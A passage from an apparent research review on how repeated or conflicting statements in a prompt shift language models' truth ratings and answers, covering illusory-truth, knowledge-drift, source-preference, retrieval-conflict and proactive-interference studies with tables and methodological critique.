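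To find out which statements moved most, Bouleimen and colleagues fitted a line to each model's ratings:

$$r' = r + \text{offset} + \text{tilt} \times (r - 4)$$

$r$ is a statement's average rating when unseen, and $r'$ is its average rating when repeated. For Gemma-3-4b's truth ratings at a temperature of 1, the offset is 0.87 and the tilt is −0.37. Repetition thus adds about 1.6 points to a statement that the model otherwise rates 2, "probably false", and about 0.1 to one that it rates 6, "probably true". On this measure, the model rates a repeated statement higher even if it learned in training that the statement is false. Some of the tilt could come from noise, though, because a statement whose first average is low by chance will tend to score higher the second time.

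The model may also have rated repeated statements higher to be consistent with its own earlier actions. In the sample conversation that Bouleimen and colleagues print, it ignores the repeated statement at first but reshares it in later feeds. By the time the model rates a repeated statement, it may therefore have endorsed that statement to its imagined followers, which it can't have done with an unseen one. Researchers could test this explanation by showing the model the tweets without asking for a reaction.

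### How much the other tweets matter

Repetition, the attribute and the choice of model together explain only 6.4% of the variance in the ratings. Differences between statements explain 24.3%. Differences between sets of feeds explain another 25.3%, so a statement's rating depends heavily on which other tweets appeared before it. In a preliminary analysis of the three open models, the standard deviation between sets of feeds was about 1.0 point, roughly the size of the largest effect of repetition on truth ratings.

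So an experimenter who ran a single test with the museum prompt could easily mistake an effect of the surrounding text for an effect of repetition. They would need to put the ten sentences into many prompts and average the results. Even then, the average could be a poor guide to any particular prompt. Bouleimen and colleagues can't tell which features of the feeds cause the variation, and each run also contains the model's own comments.

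The large number of ratings makes the results look more precise than they are. Bouleimen and colleagues report that the three runs of each set gave practically identical ratings, even at the higher temperature. If so, the second and third runs add almost no information, and the $t$-statistics, which measure an effect against its uncertainty, are too large by a factor of up to $\sqrt{3}$. This doesn't matter for Gemma-3-4b or Qwen2.5-7B, whose truth effects have $t$-statistics above 35. For Llama-3.1-8B, dividing by $\sqrt{3}$ would reduce the $t$-statistic from 3.5 to about 2.0, which is borderline.

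### From one copy to ten

Both rating studies compare statements the model has seen with statements it hasn't, so neither measures what repetition adds after the first showing. Gemma-3-4b's rise of 0.98 could come almost entirely from that first showing. The reference experiment avoids this problem by subtracting $P_1$, the result after one copy.

Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, varied the number of repetitions in a study of people. They showed participants trivia statements up to 27 times and asked for truth ratings a week later. Ratings rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of showings, so each showing added less than the one before. If the rise after $n$ showings is proportional to $\ln(n+1)$, the first showing accounts for $\ln 2/\ln 6$, or 39%, of the rise after five. We can't tell from Bouleimen and colleagues'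 data whether Gemma-3-4b follows a similar curve.

Rating a statement also differs from answering a question. Nothing in the feeds contradicted the repeated statement, and the model never had to choose between it and an alternative. A model could rate "The museum opened in 1931" one point higher after seeing it five times and still answer 1954 after reading the deed of foundation.

Fastowski and Kasneci (2024), in *Understanding Knowledge Drift in LLMs through Misinformation*, tested how repeating a false statement affects models' answers to trivia questions. From a set of 1,000 questions, they kept, for each model, only those it had answered correctly. They then put a false statement before the question, such as "Alfred Hitchcock directed 2001: A Space Odyssey", and repeated it up to ten times. The table gives the percentage of answers that remained correct, averaged over ten runs.

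| Text before the question | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5 | Mistral-7B | LLaMA-2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98.7 | 98.2 | 100.0 | 82.9 |
| One unrelated sentence | 95.8 | 91.4 | 86.6 | 73.4 |
| False statement, once | 92.1 | 78.1 | 51.6 | 35.9 |
| Twice | 75.9 | 64.2 | 35.2 | 23.1 |
| Five times | 71.0 | 59.2 | 28.7 | 18.2 |
| Ten times | 68.7 | 57.8 | 26.5 | 15.8 |

A single false statement lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by about 7 points and Mistral-7B's by about 48, but the next nine copies lowered every model's accuracy by a further 20 to 25 points. A test with only one copy would have made GPT-4o look almost immune, since an unrelated sentence alone lowered its accuracy by 3 points. Measured in odds, repetition affected GPT-4o most. Its odds of a correct answer fell from about 12 to 1 after one copy to about 2 to 1 after ten, a factor of more than five, compared with about three for the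 other models. These figures are hard to reconcile with Bouleimen and colleagues' description of GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 as resilient in this experiment.

In each model, the second copy accounts for about two-thirds of the drop between one copy and ten. On the logarithmic curve for people, it would account for only about a quarter. The early levelling-off looks more like the limit that Hu and colleagues proved for long runs of copies, although ten copies are far too few to confirm this.

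The experiment lacks two of the controls in the reference design. Fastowski and Kasneci tested one unrelated sentence but not ten, so we don't know how much of the drop comes from the longer prompt. They also recorded only whether the correct answer appeared in the output. They think the wrong answers probably repeat the false statement, but they don't report how many named Hitchcock.

### Changed answers and lost knowledge

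Fastowski and Kasneci also tried an instruction that asked for the "true and exact" answer instead of just the exact one. After ten copies, GPT-4o got 81.0% right with this instruction, compared with 68.7% with the first. For LLaMA-2-13B, the difference was only two points. GPT-4o could answer more of the questions correctly when the prompt asked for the true answer, so at least some of its errors under the first instruction don't show that repetition had replaced its knowledge. In those cases, it may have taken the repeated statement as something the user wanted it to accept.

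Fastowski and Kasneci also measured the models' uncertainty, mainly through entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over several possible tokens. A false statement given once raised uncertainty in wrong answers by up to 56.6%. Repeating the statement more times lowered that uncertainty, in one case to 52.8% below its level without any false statement. They suspect that the models become convinced of the false information.

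Copying would produce the same fall in entropy. Repeating "Alfred Hitchcock" ten times makes those tokens more probable whether or not the model treats the statement as true, and concentrating probability on a few tokens lowers entropy. The averages also cover different questions at each number of repetitions, because GPT-4o got about 8% of questions wrong when the statement appeared once and 31% when it appeared ten times.

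*When Generated Information Returns* (2026) reports that when generated text was fed back into models as input, the models reproduced false claims in full more often but explicitly endorsed them less.

### Later tests

*The Psychology of Falsehood* (2025), a survey of misinformation research, supports the general direction of these results, reporting that repetition significantly increases how often most models accept misinformation. Later experiments in *Task Matters* (2025) suggest that the effect also depends on the task. Models were given a passage that contradicted their training knowledge, with either added explanations or enough repetitions of the passage to make the prompt about as long. On tasks where the model should rely on the passage, repetition could help as much as the explanations. On tasks where it should rely on its own knowledge, the explanations often led it away from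 the right answer, and repetition did so less.

How well the model knows a fact also matters. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), which did not test repetition, found that all five of its models followed contradicting text less often when the fact was a popular one. But in one comparison, all but one model followed the text at least 95% of the time however well they knew the fact, and repetition can add almost nothing to a rate that high. The exception, a Llama model, followed the text 72% of the time on the best-known facts. GPT-4o, by contrast, had kept 92% of its correct answers after one false sentence, so whether repetition can have an effect probably depends on the form of the prompt.

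There is much less evidence on larger models and on reasoning models, which generate intermediate steps before they answer. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, tested models of about 70 billion parameters for a range of human-like biases, but their datasets cover effects such as anchoring and the order of options. *Reasoning Isn't Enough* collected 4,800 judgements of truth from eight models and found that reasoning models were less biased towards calling statements true than other models, though still more biased than people. It did not compare different numbers of repetitions. Bouleimen and colleagues tried a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, in their pilot but dropped it because its answers exceeded the length limit.

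## Repeated claims against a rival claim in the same prompt

The museum prompt contains two competing claims, and the model has to choose between them. Researchers have studied this situation mainly because of retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches a collection of documents for text related to a question and adds the results to the prompt. The results often disagree, and one side often has more documents than the other.

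### Early evidence that models follow the majority

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, asked eight models trivia questions without documents and recorded the answers. They then had ChatGPT write passages supporting a different answer, and put passages for both answers into one prompt in random order. Some of the passages came from Wikipedia. For four of the models, the table gives the percentage of cases in which the model kept its original answer, excluding cases in which it chose neither.

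| Passages for and against the model's original answer | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Llama2-70B | Vicuna-33B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 for, 2 against | 3.7 | 8.9 | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| 1 for, 2 against | 30.0 | 50.3 | 21.6 | 49.5 |
| 1 for, 1 against | 43.0 | 65.4 | 58.4 | 51.7 |
| 2 for, 2 against | 63.3 | 75.4 | 62.9 | 75.7 |
| 2 for, 1 against | 86.2 | 91.0 | 72.9 | 87.7 |
| 2 for, 0 against | 99.8 | 99.8 | 96.0 | 99.1 |

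All four models tended to give the answer most passages supported, but their training knowledge also affected their answers. GPT-4 kept its original answer half the time even when the passages were two to one against it. ChatGPT kept its answer in 43% of cases with one passage on each side and 63% with two on each side. If it had treated the passages as equally good independent reports, the two rates would have been the same, because the evidence cancels in both cases. Xie and colleagues call this confirmation bias, a preference for evidence that agrees with what one already believes. The added passages varied in kind, though, so their quality may explain some of the increase.

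Models also don't all show the bias equally. When the prompt had one passage on each side, adding another passage for ChatGPT's original answer multiplied the odds of that answer by about 8, while adding another against it divided them by less than 2. For Llama2-70B, the opposing passage had the larger effect, dividing the odds by about 5, while the supporting passage multiplied them by about 2.

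Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Tug-of-War Between Knowledge*, tested seven open models and ChatGPT on prompts that mixed true, false and irrelevant passages. They too found that models favor the answer that appears more often, which they call majority rule. On one set of questions, adding false passages cut the share of the correct answer's words that appeared in the output from 63% to 46% for LLaMA2-13B and from 72% to 61% for ChatGPT.

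### When the majority should win

Following the majority isn't a mistake in itself. Suppose $k$ independent sources, each right with probability $r$, support one answer, and a single source that is right with probability $s$ supports another. If these are the only two possible answers and they start out equally likely, a rational reader sides with the majority when

$$\left(\frac{r}{1-r}\right)^k > \frac{s}{1-s}$$

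When a social media user who is right 60% of the time makes a claim, the odds in its favor are multiplied by 1.5. A government register that is right 90% of the time multiplies the odds for its claim by 9, so it takes six independent users to outweigh it. Six copies of one user's post still multiply the odds by only 1.5, which is not enough to outweigh the register.

The majority can be much smaller when there are many possible wrong answers. With fifty possible dates, as in the earlier museum calculation, each user's factor is 73.5 and the register's is 441. Two independent users have a combined factor of about 5,400, which outweighs the register's by about 12 to 1.

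### Rival claims from named sources

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, compared a majority of different sources with one source repeated. They tested 13 open-weight models from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, ranging from 3 to 72 billion parameters.

The prompts describe fictional people, buildings, products and other entities, so training knowledge shouldn't favour either claim. In one example, two tables about a business owner called Sarah Kim differ only in her date of birth, which is 15 October 1986 in one and 14 August 1987 in the other. The model must choose one date. The experiment has 7,440 such pairs, each shown in both orders. The researchers created one table in each pair by changing a value in the original description. Without sources, the models chose the changed value between 49% and 54% of the time, so neither version had much of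 an advantage.

To measure the effect of sources, Schuster and colleagues first record the probability of answer A when neither table has a source (context $C$). They then name a source for each table (context $C'$) and subtract:

$$SP = P(A \mid C') - P(A \mid C)$$

$P$ is the probability of answer A divided by the total probability of A and B. A source preference ($SP$) of 10 points means that naming the sources moved an average of 10 percentage points of probability, over all pairs, towards the claim from A's source.

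All 13 models preferred a claim with a named source to one marked "No source available". When both claims had sources, the overall ranking put government agencies first and newspapers second, ahead of private individuals and social media users. Eleven of the models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. Models also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and users with more followers. The preference for high-circulation newspapers disappeared when the researchers relabelled the circulation figure as an article ID, so the models weren't just responding to large numbers.

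### A second copy or a second source

Schuster and colleagues then set a government agency's table against a rival claim from social media. They increased support for the rival claim in three ways and measured how far the source preference shifted from the case where one user contradicted the agency. The last column of the results table gives the shift for a rational reader, assuming the reliabilities and fifty possible dates from the earlier example. That reader gives the users' date a probability of 14% after one user's report and 92% after two independent reports.

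| Support for the rival claim | Average shift in the 13 models | Shift for the rational reader |
|---|---|---|
| One table naming two users | 6 points | 78 points if the users are independent |
| Two identical tables from two users | 34 points | 78 points if the users are independent |
| Two identical tables from one user | 30 points | 0 points |

All 13 models favored the users' claim over the agency's when two users had a table each, and also when the same user's table appeared twice. When a single table named both users, the models still favored the agency's claim. Most of the effect therefore comes from repeating the table. Putting a different user's name on the second table adds only about 4 points.

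A model could be right to side with two users against the agency if the users are independent, but it is wrong to side with one user because the same table appears twice. If a claim starts at 50%, a shift of 30 points would take it to 80%, which is where a rational reader would end up after one more independent report from a source that is right 80% of the time. The result for the shared table is harder to judge, because a reader could take two names above one table as a joint statement.

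Sources still had some influence. Repeating an unsourced table was usually enough to make models choose it over a sourced table that appeared once, but repetition had a larger effect when neither table had a source.

The shift in source preference is closely related to persistence. Subtracting one source preference from another cancels the baseline $P(A \mid C)$ and leaves the probability of the repeated claim after two copies minus its probability after one. This is the same comparison as $P_2 - P_1$ in the museum experiment, except that Schuster and colleagues average over all orders of the tables. They did not test more than two copies, so their results don't show whether the effect keeps growing with more copies.

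The experiment also has no control with an unrelated third table. But extra length is a less likely explanation here than in tests with a single claim, because unrelated text would dilute attention to both claims.

Position is a more serious problem. Many of the models strongly favored one of the two positions when the tables had no sources. With one table for each claim, using both orders balances this out, because each claim comes last half the time. With two tables for one claim and one for the other, the repeated claim comes last in two of the three possible orders. A model that always answered from the last table would therefore choose the repeated claim 67% of the time instead of 50%, a shift of 17 points, even if repetition had no effect on it. The same is true of a model that always answered from the first table. Position could therefore explain part of the average shift of 30 points,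 though not all of it, and part of the contrast with the shared table, where each claim still has only one table.

For the same reason, the average across orders can't be used to determine whether a model follows a later contradiction. Suppose a model chooses the repeated claim 65% of the time overall. It might do so at the same rate in every order, or about 98% of the time in two orders and never when the rival claim comes last. Only the order with the rival last matches the museum prompt. Xie and colleagues randomised the order when they varied the number of passages, so those results have the same limitation.

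### Reducing the effect of repetition

Schuster and colleagues first instructed the model to assess the credibility of the sources behind each option and not to let simple repetition influence its choice. This weakened the effect of repetition, and in several models it weakened that effect more than the effect of two different users, as it should. But only the largest Llama model, with 70 billion parameters, returned to the ranking it had shown without repetition.

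They then trained Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest models, to give the same answers with and without repetition. The method uses two versions of the model. The teacher stays fixed, while the student learns to reproduce the teacher's answer probabilities. If $C_U$ is a prompt without repetition and $C_R$ is the same prompt with one table repeated, the student minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = 0.2\, D\big(f_t(C_U) \,\|\, f_s(C_U)\big) + 0.8\, D\big(f_t(C_U) \,\|\, f_s(C_R)\big)$$

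Here $f_t$ and $f_s$ are the answer probabilities of the teacher and the student, and $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. The first term keeps the student close to the original model on ordinary prompts. The second penalises changes in the student's answer caused by a repeated table. The last 200 training steps use only the first term, to restore more of the original source preferences.

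The training prompts used newspapers and private individuals as sources, while the test used government agencies and social media users, along with entities that did not appear in training. The table compares the original model with the trained one, averaged over seven training runs. The trained model was also told to consider the sources' credibility.

| Comparison | Effect of repetition, before and after | Preference for the agency without repetition, before and after |
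|---|---|---|
| Agency against no source | 45.9 → 9.6 points | 29.6 → 21.5 points |
| Agency against social media user | 33.2 → 7.2 points | 3.4 → 9.1 points |

The effect of repetition fell by 79.2% in the first comparison and 78.3% in the second. Schuster and colleagues report that the method keeps at least 72.5% of the original preferences. That figure comes from the first comparison, where the model lost more than a quarter of its preference for the agency. In the second, the preference nearly tripled, so the trained model did not just behave as the original model did when no claim was repeated.

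The training takes less than an hour on one graphics processor, but it risks teaching the model to ignore agreement between independent sources. After training, the model's responses differed less between prompts where two users each had a table and prompts where both users were named above one table. If this happened because the separate tables lost influence, the model may now give two independent reports too little weight. Training that penalises any change after a repeated table doesn't teach the model when a second identical report is informative. Schuster and colleagues don't know whether the method works on more realistic documents and tasks.

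Copies can also be handled before the model reads them. Liu and colleagues propose grouping records that share an origin and giving each group one limited contribution to the prompt. Unlike deleting all but one record from each group, this keeps facts that appear in only some of the group's records. But it depends on correct grouping, since four records can form two pairs in three different ways, and each way combines different facts.

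### Retrieved documents with unequal support

Real search results are messier than two nearly identical tables. For *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) collected 15,058 web documents on 1,635 disputed yes-or-no questions, such as whether nuclear power counts as renewable. The questions average about nine documents each, and the collection as a whole is split almost evenly between yes and no.

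After reading all the documents for a question, four models agreed with the majority of them in 68% to 73% of cases. This doesn't show that they followed the majority, because the models had learned from web text and their answers before reading the documents could already have matched the majority view on the web. Only 10% to 22% of answers changed in total, and Naphade does not report how often the original answers agreed with the majority.

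A second test used only documents that opposed the model's original answer, and compared different documents with paraphrases of a single one.

| Model | Answers changed by different documents | Answers changed by paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% |
| Gemini-2.5-FL | 63.7% | 75.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.9% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% |

All four models responded more strongly to paraphrases of one document than to different documents, even though a paraphrase adds no new evidence. But it took more paraphrases than different documents to change an answer. Among the answers that changed, DeepSeek-R1-8B needed an average of 2.0 paraphrases or 1.5 different documents. One possible explanation for the stronger response is that the runs of paraphrases were longer, which would have given them more chances to change the answer. The test allowed up to ten documents,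 and one document can have any number of paraphrases, but a question has fewer than five different documents on each side on average.

These prompts also contained no rival documents, so the paraphrases competed only with what the models had learned in training. Naphade reports that models' answers became more stable when the prompt contained explicitly conflicting evidence. Paraphrases may therefore have a smaller advantage, or none, when the prompt includes both claims.

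Naphade also found that larger models changed less in response to documents, but the size of this effect is unclear. On a curve fitted to ten models, the average change in probability falls from 0.18 at one billion parameters to 0.12 at 70 billion. The change reported separately for Llama-3.1-70B is only 0.0074, which is close to the difference between its average probability of "yes" before reading (0.681) and after (0.688). If the figure is that difference, changes towards yes and no would cancel out, so the model's probabilities on individual questions may have changed much more.

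Asking the model what influenced it doesn't help much. When Naphade asked Llama-3.1-70B which document's removal would affect it most, its choice matched the results of removing each document on only 26% of questions, compared with about 11% expected from guessing among nine documents.

Some fact-checking systems use majority voting explicitly. *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) describes a procedure in which a model answers from each passage separately and the system selects the most common answer. This fails when misleading sources outnumber reliable ones. An article that appears on five websites also counts five times unless the system removes the copies first.

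### The wording of a claim

Two claims can also differ in how persuasively they are worded. Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, worded each of about 3,460 false claims in 19 ways and tested 18 models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. For the claim that London is the capital of France, the versions include a plain statement, a command to remember it, an appeal to a reference work, and a report that someone's brother believes it. The prompt contains one version of the claim and no rival, so the claim again conflicts only with what the model learned in training.

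After each version, the researchers asked whether London is the capital and, in a separate prompt, whether Paris is. They counted the model as accepting the claim only if it answered yes to London and no to Paris. They counted the opposite answers as keeping to training knowledge. They left out inconsistent answers and calculated how often the model accepted the claim in the remaining cases.

Commands, formal language, emotional appeals and appeals to authority ranked as more persuasive than expected by chance. Claims with "might" and reports of other people's beliefs ranked lower. Du and colleagues found the same pattern for these six types in a revised version of the paper, which uses ten templates for each type of wording and leaves out two models that knew too few of the facts. They also classed child-directed speech and suppositions as persuasive, and counterfactuals and questions as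 unpersuasive. Among the model families, Qwen3 stood out in the first version for accepting claims more often than the others, while Llama 3 stood out in the revised version for accepting them less often.

Some of these differences are reasonable. A claim from a reference work deserves more weight than a rumour, and "might" signals doubt. A command to remember something isn't evidence that it is true, although a model may treat it as an instruction to answer accordingly. Responses to a supposition are harder to interpret, because a model that answers "yes" after "Suppose London is the capital of France" may only be following the premise.

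Du and colleagues did not vary the number of copies, so we can't tell how many plain repetitions would match the effect of a more persuasive wording. But their results matter for designing a test with rival claims. If ten copies read "The museum might have opened in 1931" and the contradiction reads "Remember that the museum opened in 1954", the model might answer 1954 because of the wording alone. Schuster and colleagues avoided this problem by presenting both claims in identically formatted tables. An experiment with ordinary sentences would need to use the same wording for both claims or swap the wordings between them.

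## Whether the later statement wins

The museum prompt puts its contradiction last, and the experiments with rival claims couldn't isolate the effect of that position. In experiments modelled on memory research, models asked for the latest value of something often return an older one. This conflicts with the common claim that language models favour whatever they read most recently. Such a preference would give 1954 an initial advantage over the repeated 1931.

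### A stream of overwritten values

Someone who has just changed their phone number may keep giving out the old one. Psychologists call this proactive interference: earlier material disturbs the recall of later material. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, built a test of it for language models. The prompt names some categories to track and then gives a stream of values that replace one another. A shortened stream in the same format looks like this:

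> visual art: Braque; tools: plunger; visual art: Pollock; landform: valley; tools: hammer; landform: dune

The model then has to give the current value of each category, here Pollock, hammer and dune. The full test had 46 categories, and each took between 3 and 400 successive values, so the longest streams contained 18,400 pairs. Wang and Sun mixed the categories at random but never gave the same one two values in a row.

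Accuracy fell roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of values per category, $U$:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx a - b \log U$$

Accuracy therefore fell by about the same number of points each time $U$ doubled, whether from 3 values to 6 or from 200 to 400. The medium-sized and large models started with perfect accuracy. At 400 values per category, the large ones still answered relatively well, but all but one of the medium-sized ones had dropped to zero. Wang and Sun finished their experiments in May 2025, so newer models may stay accurate with more values per category.

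The wrong answers were mostly values that the stream had already replaced. They tended to come from just before the latest value when there were few updates, and from much further back when there were more. With the most updates, models increasingly gave values that had never appeared, although many errors still came from the first few updates.

Longer streams could lower accuracy through length alone, so Wang and Sun also kept the stream fixed and varied how many categories they asked about. Each category in this version had at least 124 older values. Llama 4 Maverick gave nearly every latest value correctly when asked about two categories, but fewer than 5% when asked about all 46. Much of the fall in the main experiment may therefore come from having to report 46 answers at once. This control is relevant to the museum case because the question there is about one thing.

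The layout matters too. When all the values for one category came in an unbroken run, accuracy stayed almost perfect until the run reached a certain length, which differed between models, and then collapsed to near zero. The museum prompt has this layout, with ten sentences about one date followed by another date, but ten copies are probably too few to reach that length in a capable model.

### Instructions to forget

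The contradiction in the museum prompt could include an instruction to disregard the earlier date. Wang and Sun tried something similar, inserting an instruction to forget all previous updates to a category. At 100 values per category, this raised accuracy by less than 10 points, and GPT-4.1-mini did worse with it. The errors then clustered on the values immediately before the instruction.

Wang and Sun also prompted models to give the answer's location in the text before the answer itself. The models correctly located it at the very end, but their recall didn't improve. In three of four pairs, reasoning models did no better than their ordinary counterparts. In the fourth, reasoning improved on the weakest of the ordinary models.

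Only a fabricated exchange made a large difference. Before the last 120 updates, Wang and Sun inserted a user's question about the current values, an invented reply from the assistant, and a new request that introduced the remaining updates. With 150 values per category, Gemini 2.0 Flash then did as well as it had with 30 to 45. A boundary between conversation turns seems to separate old text from new much better than a sentence asking the model to separate them. But it reduces the influence of everything before it, including text that the model still needs.

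None of these instructions gives a reason to think the old values were wrong. A model might respond differently to a claim about the evidence, such as "The date 1931 is a misprint", than to a request to forget.

### First values against latest values

Later material can also disrupt recall of earlier material, which psychologists call retroactive interference. For example, a person may be unable to remember their old phone number after learning a new one. In comparable memory tests with people, this is usually the stronger of the two effects.

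Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, tested 39 models on streams like Wang and Sun's, with up to 300 values for each of 46 categories. They asked for either the first value of every category or the latest. Average accuracy on first values was 94% with three values per category, 96% with 50, 73% with 100 and 25% with 300. Average accuracy on latest values also started at 94% but fell to 3%.

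They plotted each model's accuracy against the logarithm of the number of values and used the area under the curve as its score. A model that always answered correctly would score about 188. The table gives the scores of five of the models.

| Model | Score for first values | Score for latest values |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 178.4 | 170.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 162.5 | 123.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 176.9 | 118.6 |
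| Llama 3.1 70B | 134.6 | 87.1 |
| o1 | 186.4 | 22.0 |

All 39 models scored higher on first values, so proactive interference was stronger than retroactive interference in every one. The average gap was 69.5 points, with a standard deviation across models of about 40 points. Chattaraj and Raj divide the average by the standard deviation to get an effect size, Cohen's $d$, of 1.73. Psychologists conventionally call 0.8 large. Because this standard deviation measures how much the gap varies between models, a high $d$ mainly shows that the direction of the effect is consistent.

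Part of the gap probably isn't caused by interference. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored 22.0, exactly what a model would score if it answered perfectly with three values per category and got nothing right with ten or more. It found every first value in streams thirty times as long, so an output limit or a formatting problem seems a likelier cause than interference. Wang and Sun had found that reasoning models reached their output limit on this task. Without the six reasoning models, the average gap is still large, at about 60 points.

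The layout may also make first values easier to find. Each stream appears to open with one value for each of the 46 categories, so a model can give the first values by copying the opening block. The latest values are more scattered. If the shuffling covers all the updates, a reader working backwards from the end would have to read about 200 pairs to find all 46.

Chattaraj and Raj attribute the gap to the design of transformers. Every later token can attend to an early one, so early text has more chances to influence the result. But their scores suggest that training matters at least as much. The seven Claude models have an average gap of 17 points, while the other 32 models average 81. If the design of transformers alone produced the effect, we wouldn't expect one company's models to have a much smaller gap.

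Wang and Sun found that larger models resist proactive interference better, while Chattaraj and Raj found no clear relationship between model size and resistance. Wang and Sun's result is easier to trust because they used only open models for this analysis, and those models' sizes are public. Chattaraj and Raj had to estimate the sizes of closed models, and they gave GPT-5-nano the same 2.5 trillion parameters as GPT-5.

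Another disagreement concerns invented answers, which Wang and Sun found increasingly often at high levels of interference. When Chattaraj and Raj asked for the latest value, they classed only 0.2% of the errors as invented. In 56% of the errors, the model gave an older value from the right category, and in most of the rest it gave no value. With three values per category, the older values it gave came mainly from the start of the stream. In longer streams, their average position moved towards the middle, as it would if the model were choosing among old values at random. So a strong bias towards the first statement can't explain most of the errors in long streams.

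### Overwriting and contradicting

In the stream experiments, an overwritten value was correct until something replaced it. The later "Pollock" doesn't make the earlier "Braque" false, whereas the museum can't have opened in both 1931 and 1954. The stream prompts also specify which value to report, so a wrong answer is a failure of recall. The museum question doesn't specify which of the two claims to accept. A model could correctly identify 1954 as the last date given and still answer 1931 because it treats the earlier statements as more reliable.

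The streams also contain many different old values, while the museum prompt repeats one, so persistence could be stronger there than the stream results suggest. Suppose, as in the toy calculation for one attention head, that the latest value has 20 times the weight of each older one, and that the model's answer probabilities are proportional to these weights. With 100 different old values, the latest has a probability of 17% and each old one has 0.8%, so a model that always gives its most probable answer would still be right. If all 100 old values are "1931", that answer has a probability of 83%, and the same model would give it instead of the latest value.

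The effect could also go the other way, because a prompt in which a date changes once is much easier to follow than one in which it changes a hundred times. Wang and Sun suggest an experiment that would settle this. In people, an old pairing typically interferes more with a new one if it was presented more times beforehand, and varying the number of repetitions in a prompt would show whether the same is true of models. No published study appears to have tested this by repeating one set of statements and then contradicting it.

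Xie (2026), in *Learning to Forget*, argues that old entries outweigh the current one because there are so many of them. The proposed fix adds a component that marks an entry as superseded when a later one concerns the same thing, and a small network that then lowers the attention scores of outdated entries. The network can lower a score by as much as 23, and a lead of 6.9 is enough for the current entry to offset a thousand outdated copies. With this method, a model with only 793,000 parameters was 97% accurate after ten rounds of overwriting, while the other methods tested stayed below 18%.

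On the museum prompt, this component would tend to suppress all ten copies of 1931 once the contradiction appeared. In the swapped order, it would tend to suppress 1954 and the first nine copies of 1931, leaving only the last copy. The method treats the most recent statement as current, regardless of its source. That works well for a log of blood pressure readings, but it would work poorly for choosing between a deed of foundation and a later rumour.

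### An old value repeated after the change

The closest published experiment repeats an old value after the new one, rather than before it. *When Context Changes* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B on dialogues in which a user's preferences changed, each followed by a question about a current preference. The current value was always far from the question, but in some dialogues the user mentioned the previous value again near the question.

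When the text mentioned an old value again, the model gave an old value in 75.5% to 94.5% of cases, depending on how close another updated preference was to the question. Without the repeated mention, and with that other preference nearby, it gave an old value in 16% of cases. When the text explicitly marked the repeated value as historical, the rate was 25.5%.

The equivalent in the museum prompt would be a statement for 1931, then the contradiction, then 1931 again just before the question. One repetition there had a very large effect, but the experiment can't separate the effect of having two mentions from that of the second one's position. Some of the answers counted as errors may also be reasonable. The paper notes that a user who mentions jazz again after switching to rock might have switched back. A sentence about when a museum opened can't be read that way, since opening dates don't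 change.

### Recency by position and by date

Evidence that models favour later text comes mostly from prompts with only a few competing sources. *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026) gave models conflicting evidence, some of it more recent than the rest. Models generally did better when the more recent source also came later in the prompt, which is consistent with a bias toward later text. Order mattered more for some of the Qwen3 models than for Google's Gemma models, which were accurate in either order.

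This is compatible with strong proactive interference. A later position could give a statement a fixed advantage, enough to outweigh one or two competing statements but not hundreds. The models Chattaraj and Raj tested averaged 94% on latest values when each category had three values. The tasks also differ, because a question about the latest value tests whether a model can find it, while an open conflict between sources tests which one its answer follows.

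In other tests, models favoured earlier text even in short prompts. *Lost-in-the-Later* (2025) measured how much of a 50-sentence text models used in their answers, and found that they used later parts less. Shuffling the sentences changed the pattern by only about 5%, so Wikipedia's ordering of facts doesn't explain it. However, the sentences did not contradict one another, and a model that leaves a late sentence out of its answer might still detect a conflict between such a sentence and earlier text.

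Naphade found a similar advantage for early text when documents did conflict. Models were significantly less likely to change their original answer when documents supporting it came first. The museum prompt has the same order, but training knowledge doesn't support its early statements. Repetition still had some effect in Naphade's conflicts. The models detected the conflict more than 89.8% of the time and attributed documents to the correct side more than 76.2% of the time, so failing to notice the contradiction can't explain most of the cases in which they kept their answer.

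"Recent" can also refer to date rather than position. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, added invented publication dates to passages and asked seven models to rank them by relevance. Passages with newer dates moved up in all seven models' rankings, in some cases by as many as 95 places, and the average publication year of the top ten shifted forward by up to 4.78 years. The effect was smaller in larger models.

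An experimenter who wants to measure the effect of position should leave dates out of the statements or give both sides the same one, because a model might follow the passage for 1954 only because it has a newer date than the copies. A newer date is a good reason to trust a statement about something that changes, such as a patient's medication, but a much weaker reason to trust one about when a museum opened, since an older document may have been written closer to the event. In *When Text and Numbers Disagree*, most models handled conflicts better when the sources differed in date than when they differed in stated reliability, so labelling the copies as unreliable may change a model's answer less than labelling them as old.

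### One strong item in ten positions

Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, measured how position affects judgement rather than recall. The models read short summaries of biological experiments and then gave the probability that a hypothesis was true, such as that a drug raises a certain gene's activity in a certain type of cancer cell.

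In one test, a single strong piece of supporting evidence appeared first, fourth, seventh or tenth in a list of ten. The other nine items were neutral and stayed in the same order. A model that ignored position would state the same probability each time. The test used 256 hypotheses in each of three areas of biology.

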